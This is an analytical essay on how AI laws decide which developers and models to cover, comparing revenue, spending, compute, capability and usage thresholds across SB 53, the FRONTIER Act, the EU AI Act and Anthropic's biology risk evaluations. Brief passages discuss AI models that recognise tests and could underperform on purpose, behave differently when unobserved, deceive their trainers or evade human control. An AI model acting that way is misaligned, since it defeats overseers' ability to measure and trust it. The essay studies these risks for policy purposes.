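SB 53 had no revenue test until July 2025, when its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add one of $100 million a year to spare startups. The committee's July 2025 analysis of *SB 53* traces the figure to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The amendment adopted only the revenue figure. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the later increase to $500 million among the changes made to address opposition. The committee's reasons for both figures concerned the burden on companies, not the danger of their models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still counts which companies to cover among the design choices California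 faces as it implements the law.

The federal FRONTIER Act measures both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. To be large, a frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, or about $17 million and $333 million a year. The very large tier starts above $5 billion in revenue and at $10 billion in spending, or about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion a year. The bill's revenue requirement for a large developer is therefore far lower than California's $500 million in a single year, and the spending requirement mostly determines which developers qualify.

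Revenue and spending thresholds cover different companies because an AI developer can spend investors' money for years before it sells much. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors. But California counts all of a company's revenue, including a retailer's grocery sales, so the figure may have nothing to do with AI. Spending on AI development is a better guide to how much risky work a company is doing, though it doesn't show whether the company can easily afford to comply.

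The two regimes also differ in timing. If a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million in February 2027, California does not treat it as large until January 2028, because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals would be recalculated on the first day of every month. Once the bill had been in force for a year, a developer that newly qualified as large would have 90 days to publish its framework.

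### How affiliates count

All these revenue and spending tests combine a developer's figures with those of its affiliates. Affiliates are, broadly, businesses that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. California would treat a laboratory with $60 million in revenue as small if it were independent, but as large if it belonged to a group that earns $30 billion. A rich company therefore can't escape the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

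Investors are harder to classify. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. Whether they do depends on control, which a shareholder with a small stake and no special rights would not normally have. The question matters more for a laboratory that has sold a large minority stake to a technology company, especially if the investor can block important decisions.

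The FRONTIER Act's definition refers only to control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns the developer's shares directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, since a direct parent is the most obvious affiliate, but Congress should correct it before a company relies on it.

### Three developers compared

Three invented companies show how much the choice of measure matters. The first is a research laboratory funded mostly by investors, the second is a retailer that has trained one shopping assistant, and the third is a very large technology company that gets good results from many smaller models. All three offer their models in the United States and Europe, and none has a controlling outside owner. Their training costs are based on the 2024 price above.

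| | Laboratory | Retailer | Technology giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, in operations | 2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Compute cost of that model | $140 million | $77 million | $56 million |
| Total revenue, last calendar year | $60 million | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| Total revenue, last 36 months | $90 million | $85 billion | $250 billion |
| Revenue from AI, last calendar year | $60 million | $40 million | $20 billion |
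| AI development spending, last calendar year | $2 billion | $150 million | $15 billion |
| AI development spending, last 36 months | $4 billion | $400 million | $35 billion |

The next table includes a newer proposal from Anthropic (2026), a developer that would have to comply with it. The proposal covers developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

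| Rule | Laboratory | Retailer | Technology giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws | Lighter duties | All duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developer | Lighter duties | None |
| EU AI Act | Model presumed to carry systemic risk | Model presumed to carry systemic risk | Model presumed to carry systemic risk |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Yes | No | Yes |
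| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | No | No |
| New York's original RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |

California places its heaviest duties on the retailer and lighter ones on the laboratory, which spends 13 times as much on AI each year. The FRONTIER Act would do the opposite. But if the laboratory had earned only $45 million over the 36 months, it would have fallen outside the bill's large tier, however much it spent. A company could raise $20 billion from investors, build very capable models for its own use and owe only the lighter duties until its revenue was high enough. Anthropic's proposal avoids this gap by letting a company qualify on either revenue or spending, whereas the bill requires both.

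No American law or bill in the table covers the giant, because none of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it trained one model above that threshold, it would become a large developer in California and a very large one under the FRONTIER Act. SB 53's transparency reports would still cover only the new model, even if the giant's strength came mainly from running the smaller ones together. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the giant's duties would cover all its risky AI work.

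### Dangerous models at small companies

A size threshold will miss any small company that builds a dangerous model. Governor Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. As prices fall, many more companies will be able to afford a run of 10^26 operations, and a revenue threshold will exempt most of them from the heavier duties.

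Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They argue it would still be necessary, because the companies with the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, such as models that deceive the people training them. They admit they have no very good answer for companies behind the frontier. A second set of size thresholds could work while only a few such companies had those abilities. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are most confident about public spending to protect critical infrastructure, including by using frontier models.

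This reply is convincing for disclosure rules meant to give governments early warning, since new abilities will probably appear first at the best-funded companies. It is much less convincing for rules meant to prevent attacks with models that many small companies can build. Existing laws partly address this problem. The states require frontier developers of every size to report incidents, and the EU can designate smaller models, a power CSIS contrasts with the fixed American tests.

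### Disputes over the accounts

A company might also structure its operations to stay below a dollar threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a concern that SB 53 encourages this by creating a regulatory cliff at $500 million in revenue. A developer heading for $505 million in 2026 could delay a $10 million contract from December to January and avoid the heavier duties for all of 2027. The FRONTIER Act leaves less room for this because the period it totals moves forward every month, so a short delay would postpone the duties only briefly.

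Splitting research among several companies is a more serious form of evasion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this in other fields. Courts can look past a company's separate legal status when its owners abuse it, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. SB 1047 would have directed courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliates had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith attempts to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

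Honest disagreements over spending may be harder to settle than deliberate evasion. Companies routinely report their revenue, but their accounts have no standard line for AI development. Suppose a developer pays $2 billion for chips and uses them both to train models and to answer customers' requests. If it attributes 40 percent of the cost to training, it has spent $800 million on development. If it attributes 55 percent, it has spent $1.1 billion, enough for the FRONTIER Act's large tier.

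The bill counts money "attributable to" development, training, modification, security or evaluation, whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. That accounting choice therefore does not change the total, but the bill gives no rule for dividing the cost of shared equipment. Spending will also understate the scale of a laboratory's work if an investor that owns data centres supplies it with discounted computing. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using market prices.

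These disputes mostly affect companies near a threshold. A developer that spends $15 billion a year will exceed a $1 billion threshold under any plausible division of its costs. Under a compute threshold, even the richest developer can dispute whether its largest model exceeds the limit.

### Compute as an entry condition

The enacted American laws and the FRONTIER Act apply their size tests only to companies that have already trained a model above 10^26 operations. A size test used this way can exempt a company from the heavier duties but cannot bring in one that the compute test missed. It therefore does not fix the problem when training compute fails to track danger, as the technology giant's position shows. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept combining a compute trigger with company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step, but warn that this keeps some of the drawbacks of regulating by model.

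A good practical reason to keep some compute condition is that, without one, the law has to define in words which AI spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to human thought. A carmaker that spends $3 billion a year on self-driving software could argue for a long time about whether its research has that aim. A count of training operations would often settle the matter sooner. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that SB 53's two thresholds together give the law a clear and narrow scope, at least for now.

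A lower compute condition would keep much of this clarity and reach more of the companies that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan. Anthropic's proposal sets it at 10^25 operations. A run of that size costs about $7 million, which almost any company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI could easily afford. The dollar thresholds would therefore mostly determine which companies the law covers.

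## The case for thresholds on what a model can do

Training compute and company spending show which models might be dangerous. Some critics want legislators to name the dangerous abilities instead and require developers to test for them. Such a law would cover a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, however little it cost to train, but not a much larger model that can't.

In August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress give this task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI would consult companies, define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update the definition regularly. Maldonado leaves CAISI to choose the capabilities, tests and passing scores, and those choices are most of the difficulty.

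### Why supporters prefer capability

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A threshold set on capability instead of compute removes the first proxy, so it should stay accurate when developers learn to get more capability out of the same compute.

Maldonado's examples include distillation and two ways of shrinking a finished model: storing its parameters less precisely and deleting the least useful ones. The smaller model keeps much of the larger one's behaviour, so two models with the same abilities can fall under different rules. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that training models to reason may make total compute a worse proxy over time.

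People inside AI companies have made similar complaints. Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in 2024 while leading the research lab of the AI company Cohere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, cites her in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) when it warns that compute thresholds may miss small dangerous models and overload evaluators with large benign ones.

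The Forum also considers limiting risk itself. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long accident records and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable record. The Forum therefore treats capability as a compromise, since it is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after he vetoed SB 1047, recommends choosing thresholds based on a law's purpose. If legislators want to discourage the misuse of a dangerous ability, tests of that ability may be the right measure. US law already regulates children's products this way, with laboratory tests and a lead limit of 100 parts per million. The report also notes that outsiders can rerun a capability test but may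 need access to a company's computing records to check its training compute.

### How to build a capability threshold

A regulator or developer first names a harm, such as an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, and then works out what prevents people from causing it today. If the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled virologists, the concern is a model that can do a virologist's work.

Evaluators can't directly measure a model's ability to help people build a weapon, because they can't let anyone build one. They must instead use a safer test, such as a set of laboratory problems, and set a threshold score, often by comparison with human experts. They also need a safety margin, because testers may not bring out a model's full ability and users may later give it better tools. If experts average 60 percent, for example, a cautious regulator might require safeguards for any model that scores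 above 45 percent.

A capability threshold also relies on a proxy, because it uses a test score to represent the ability. How well the threshold works depends largely on how closely the score matches the ability.

### Biological weapons in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's test reports. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use it.

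CB-2 concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The policy's test case is a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and deploy such a weapon. A model crosses CB-2 if it can do that specialist's job.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September, reports how the company applied both thresholds. For CB-1, Anthropic ran automated tests and decided what score would count as notable on each.

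| Test | Notable score | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the human experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All five met for 1 of 10 |

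The model reached the notable score on every test except the last. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work in a laboratory. Anthropic concluded only that the model may cross CB-1, and treats it as if it had. The safety margin is therefore to apply the safeguards whenever the company can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. These safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests and security against theft of the parameters.

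For CB-2, Anthropic relied much more on human judgment. Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another rated it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

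In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model.

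That result suggests the model can replace some scarce expertise. But reviewers also found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten, figures that turned out to be guesses, and few new ideas. Users without expertise tended to carry such errors forward. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross CB-2 but still restricted access to some advanced biology research.

These decisions have become harder. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it described its finding on CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again put the model below CB-2, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

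Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, to be below the threshold. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to clarify what higher number would have changed it. A developer can manage without such a number, but a law that used CB-2 to decide which companies have a duty would need either a number or an official with the power to decide.

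### Capability in existing law

President Biden's 2023 executive order defined dangerous models broadly and gave three abilities as examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block those abilities. But companies' reporting duties depended on compute until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed conditions, so the list of abilities had little direct effect on who had to report.

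California legislators considered a capability test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match the performance of such a model in 2024 on common benchmarks. This second test would have covered efficient models trained with less compute. Legislators later removed it and added the $100 million cost test, which could only narrow the law.

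The SB 1047 clause compared every future model with those of one particular year. The EU AI Act's standard rises as models improve, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk category even if its training took less than 10^25 operations. The Act provides for evaluating these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but does not name any weapon or other specific danger.

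A fixed standard and a moving one cover increasingly different sets of models as the technology improves. Suppose a model released in 2026 can give a novice serious help with a weapon. By 2028, it may be far behind the best models and no longer have high-impact capabilities in the EU's sense, but the novice could still use it in the same way. A law that named the ability would still cover the model, along with a growing number of others. Maldonado praises the European definition because it moves with the technology. She wants the category to stay relatively small and to reflect the capabilities behind catastrophic risk, but once many models have those capabilities, CAISI would have to give up one of these aims.

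The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. A warning from a scientific panel can prompt such a decision. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision, two of which concern the number of users. The other five are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
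- training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results and other evaluations of its capabilities.

None of these five criteria has a set cutoff, so the Commission has to weigh them case by case. It can therefore cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold, but a developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will be covered.

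SB 53 requires large developers to set capability thresholds in their frameworks. These thresholds determine which of a company's own commitments apply, not whether the law covers the company. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 and the European code of practice, separate from its voluntary policy, and assessed Mythos 5.1 against the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds under both.

### Weaknesses of tests as legal triggers

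Capability tests need a trained model, so the results could come early enough for regulators to act before release but too late for some duties. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules on training data, which a company can't sensibly follow if it learns only after training that they apply. Testing during training would help, and a law could require it at set intervals. Anthropic already evaluates several versions of a model along the way.

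A low score may also reflect poor testing. Models trained to refuse questions about weapons do badly on weapons tests, but someone who stole the model's parameters might be able to remove the refusals. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without that training.

Testers can also give a model too few resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence, agrees that the model probably did not cross CB-2 but questions a test on designing RNA sequences. Human participants had up to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50, while Anthropic pays researchers in the field the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The review recommends publishing how the score changes as the developer spends more on running the model. If a law set a threshold score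 but not a testing budget, a company could stay below the threshold by spending little on the test.

Scores can also become too high to be useful. Mythos 5.1 and two earlier Claude models all scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, so passing that test no longer distinguishes one from another. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials with people might give a clearer answer, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

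In a test of its ability to run covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range for Anthropic's second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. A company can record such a result and then decide what to do, but a law based on the threshold has to specify whether its duties apply while the result is unresolved.

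Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish a test from real use, even when it didn't mention the difference. He agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists, as a limit of its work on misaligned models, that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognises a biology test would still have to underperform on purpose to lower its score. Such awareness is a more immediate problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model obeys its instructions when it thinks nobody is checking.

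The most serious objection to thresholds like those under SB 53 is that the companies write them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that the CB-2 threshold had previously focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May, Anthropic changed it to require that a model could replace world-leading specialists, and called this a clarification. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, the model might have crossed the threshold on that finding.

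Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. CAISI would fill part of that role under Maldonado's proposal. A government definition would stop companies from choosing their own thresholds, but CAISI's tests would saturate as quickly as anyone else's.

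### Doubtful results and a two-stage design

A law can deal with unclear test results by placing the burden of proof on the developer. Once a model does well on a quick test, the developer would have to apply safeguards unless it could show with better evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability. Anthropic's treatment of CB-1 works much like this. Some models would carry safeguards they didn't need, and those safeguards would block some legitimate work. That seems acceptable if the rule requires extra security or closer monitoring, but it would be much harder to justify if the rule banned release.

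Many supporters of capability tests accept a two-stage design like Heim and Koessler's, in which developers must test only models above a compute threshold, because testing every model would be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as an initial filter, and the Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view.

An invented example shows how the compute filter reduces testing but misses some dangerous models. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous. The filter selects 56 models for testing, including 16 of the dangerous ones. The tests detect three quarters of the dangerous models they are used on and wrongly flag a tenth of the harmless ones.

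| | Test every model | Filter by compute, then test |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,000 | 56 |
| Dangerous models found | 15 | 12 |
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 8 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | 98 | 4 |

The filter cuts the number of tests by 94 percent and nearly eliminates false alarms, but three more dangerous models go undetected. The result depends on how well compute predicts danger. If only 8 of the 20 dangerous models exceeded the compute threshold, the tests would find 6 of them, and even perfect tests could find no more than 8.

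A two-stage law therefore needs some way to reach dangerous models below the threshold. The EU's power to designate models provides one, especially if the scientific panel learns of a surprising ability early. Legislators could also lower the compute threshold and make the first round of tests cheaper. Developers would run a few automated tests on many models and would have to pay for expert panels or laboratory trials only for those that scored high. Anthropic already sometimes skips its most demanding studies for models that don't advance the frontier. In its policy on automated AI research, it also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger lighter versions of the same safeguards.

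## The case for thresholds on how widely and where a model is used

A capability test gives the same score whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Supporters of thresholds on use want the law to treat those cases differently, because harm also depends on how many people rely on a model and what it is connected to. A chatbot that slants its answers about an election will hardly affect the result with a thousand users, but it might with a hundred million. The same model may have only a few hundred users inside its developer's laboratory and still be able to edit the company's code or start training runs.

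### Harms that grow with the number of users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the case for counting users. It defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact directly with the model. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

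The harms that concern Röttger and colleagues come mostly from bias in ordinary use. A model might reinforce gender stereotypes when it writes stories, or argue against AI regulation whenever it is asked about it. Each conversation has little effect, but millions can shift what a society believes. A model doesn't have to be especially capable to do this. The researchers think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, though they concede that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

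Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view in their report for California. They argue that a threshold on a model's impact suits a law meant to address large-scale disruption from the adoption of AI, and that the number of commercial users could show which models many businesses depend on. They add that the type of use matters as well as the amount. Ten thousand employers who screen job applicants with a model may do more harm than ten million people who ask it for recipes, but a simple user count would rank the recipe users higher.

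The EU AI Act already takes a model's reach into account. Two of its Annex XIII criteria concern users. One is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no cutoff. The other is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Even when that presumption applies, the Commission still has to decide whether to classify the model.

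It is unclear whether popularity alone could justify that decision. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, interprets the Act as requiring the Commission to find that a model has high-impact capabilities before designating it. But the European Commission's *Recital 111* page refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of models above the compute threshold, which suggests that impact could be enough. On the stricter reading, a large number of users strengthens the case for designating a model with high-impact capabilities but can't justify designating a model that lacks them.

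Some of the resulting duties would also be a poor fit for a popular but weak model. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The four risks that the draft singled out all came from frontier capabilities. Protecting a model's parameters from theft does not reduce its political bias, although a general duty to assess and reduce risks could cover that bias.

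### How to count users

The EU's count of registered business users is simple but crude, because a bank with 50,000 employees and a shop that never used its account may each count as one user. Röttger and colleagues would instead count the people who use a model each month, with a minimum number of requests to exclude one-off visitors.

Every organisation that makes a model available would report its own user count, including companies that host other developers' models. Hosts would count registered users, or internet addresses where users don't register. Operators of large apps would also have to report, because many businesses connect their apps to a model through a programming interface (API), and a single API account can represent a million people. If 3 million people use a model through its developer's chatbot, 1.5 million through a travel app and 800,000 through an independent host,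 a regulator would add these to get 5.3 million. The total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

They suggest that providers should start reporting once they have some thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of organisations. Reach should be relevant to systemic risk, they suggest, only once a model has millions of users. There is no good public data yet on how many Europeans use each model, so they propose collecting reports for several months before setting exact numbers. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

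A bill in Congress already contains a number. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which three members introduced in March, would cover a company if its model meets any one of four tests:

- more than 10 million monthly users, including people who use the model through another company's service;
- more than 10 million monthly downloads, for models that people typically download once and then run themselves;
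- high performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, civil rights or similar interests;
- more than 10^26 operations of training compute.

The bill's requirements are well suited to widely used models. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would require companies to describe their training data and report how their models perform on questions about medicine, elections, hiring and other sensitive subjects. It could also update the user and download thresholds by regulation.

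### Models that never leave the company

A user threshold in the millions would never apply to a model that only its developer's staff can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why such a model can still be dangerous. Companies often give employees versions trained to comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Internal models may also have permission to run code on company servers, change the instructions of other models or launch training runs. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's code.

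Kwon and Casper examined two state laws, a federal bill and the EU's rules. The table combines their findings with the later FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | How it treats internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covers a model that a company builds into a system for its own use; the code requires risk assessment throughout the model's life | Detailed model reports are due only when a company places a model on the market |
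| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and send officials regular summaries of its risks | The laws require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside, but don't define the word |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, 2025) | Developers must provide code, training data and parameters on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody |
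| FRONTIER Act (House bill, 2026) | Large developers' frameworks must cover the decision to use a model internally | The definitions don't say when testing becomes internal use |

The uncertainty about EU law arises because the Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but refers to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. A recital mostly resolves this by treating a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption should not cover a model that speeds up commercial AI development.

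The FRONTIER Act would also give the government a power that the state laws lack. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary could use this power only after learning about the model.

Detecting internal use is the hardest problem Kwon and Casper identify. Internal use produces none of the user complaints, outside researchers' tests or news coverage that follow a public release. Under the Senate bill, officials could request a company's code and parameters, but they would first need to know that the company had a model worth asking about. Under New York's registration rule, officials learn which large developers exist but not what those developers run internally. The state laws require only summaries of risk assessments, so officials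 can't check the summaries against the underlying test results.

An assessment can also go out of date. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then trains it on company data every day in February and gradually connects it to more tools. By March the model may be far more capable, although no single change seemed important. Both the EU code and the state laws largely let the company decide when changes are big enough to require a new assessment or disclosure.

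### Triggers for internal use

Kwon and Casper weigh several triggers without recommending one. A law could base its trigger on a model's function and apply when the company relies on the model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Such a trigger is closely tied to the actual danger and avoids arguments over whether the work counts as research. But the company would have to report these facts, and a regulator would struggle to check them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York under which companies alone decided whether the rules applied to them, and many concluded that they didn't.

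Access is probably the easiest of these functions to define. A law could require a company to notify the government before giving a model permission to change production code or start a large training run without human approval. Companies generally keep records of such permissions, which an inspector could examine. Proving that staff had come to rely on a model would be much harder.

Kwon and Casper also consider a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total number of operations a company uses to run a model. A company could run a new model up to the limit but would have to meet the law's requirements before continuing. This would be harder to game than a description of the model's purpose, and it would limit how long a model operated without the required security. It would also avoid the problem of gradual change, because small amounts of use count toward the total even when each seems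 unimportant. The drawback is that harmless work, such as writing a million summaries, can use more compute than a dangerous experiment.

This measure adds information that a user count lacks. For example, at two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token.

| | Public chatbot | Internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1,000 |
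| Tokens per user per day | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Total tokens per day | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Inference compute per day | 2 × 10^22 operations | 2 × 10^22 operations |

A threshold of 10 million users would cover the chatbot but not the laboratory, where each researcher keeps many agents running. Both would reach a threshold of 10^25 operations of inference compute after 500 days. A legislator worried about internal research would want a much lower compute threshold, but there is no established evidence on where to set it.

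### Whether regulators could measure inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed three schemes with compute benchmarks (the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code for frontier AI) and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The survey is small, and its finding is more accurate for thresholds than for duties in general, because the EU code names increased inference compute as a possible reason to update a model report, as Kwon and Casper note. The House transparency bill would also let the Federal Trade Commission revise a threshold for "monthly output instances", but none of the bill's four tests uses one. The reference is probably left over from an earlier draft.

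Ansari also rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the running of models. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already operates the necessary technology commercially. Token accounting is the most useful for a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service record the tokens in each request for billing, and these records can include the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The companies also link requests to customer accounts and limit how fast each customer can use a model. A regulator could therefore ask for a model's monthly token total without waiting for new technology.

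Methods for proving that the total is correct are much less advanced. Ansari expects services to need two or three years before they can offer certificates from secure hardware showing which model ran. Cryptographic proofs of each output need more research. His ratings assume a mostly cooperative provider. He judged 17 of the 20 methods inadequate against a government that runs models on its own infrastructure, and the other three only partly effective.

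His evidence comes from services that companies sell to customers. It doesn't show that laboratories meter their own researchers' use in the same way, although they have good reason to track such an expensive resource. A law on internal use would have to require these records explicitly.

Privacy is less of an obstacle to an inference threshold than to other kinds of monitoring. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, but the total number of operations a model performs in a month reveals almost nothing about any one user. However, as developers find ways to do the same work with fewer operations, a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the activity it was meant to cover.

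### What counts of use miss

User numbers can be measured only after release, too late to trigger duties that apply to training or to tests before launch. This matters less for duties that apply while a model is in use, such as monitoring for bias or publishing known limitations. Companies also often know beforehand that a new model will go into a product with, say, 50 million users, and a law could count those expected users, much as the EU counts planned training compute.

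Users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to count. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of these models may not know who uses them, and a model run on a private computer sends no usage records. Röttger and colleagues reply that hosting companies could report their users, and that people who run a model only for themselves are unlikely to add up to the millions that matter for reach. This is reasonable for social harms such as bias, but it doesn't help a regulator find the one group using a downloaded model to plan an attack.

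The House bill's download test is a weak substitute. One company can download a model once and serve 5 million customers, while an automated system can download it thousands of times for a single team. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts for this purpose because they don't show how many people use a model each month, or how many of those people are in the EU. The bill also exempts fully open-source models, however many people use them.

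A low user count is poor evidence that a capable model is safe, because a catastrophe may need only one user. Defenders of user thresholds can answer that more users mean more potential attackers. If one person in ten million wants to build a weapon, a model with 100 million users would have about ten such users, and a model with 1,000 users would probably have none. But attackers don't choose models at random, and they may look for an obscure model with weak safeguards or steal one that its developer has never released. The House bill allows for this by making high use one of several ways to qualify, so a model with few users can still be covered because of its abilities or training compute.

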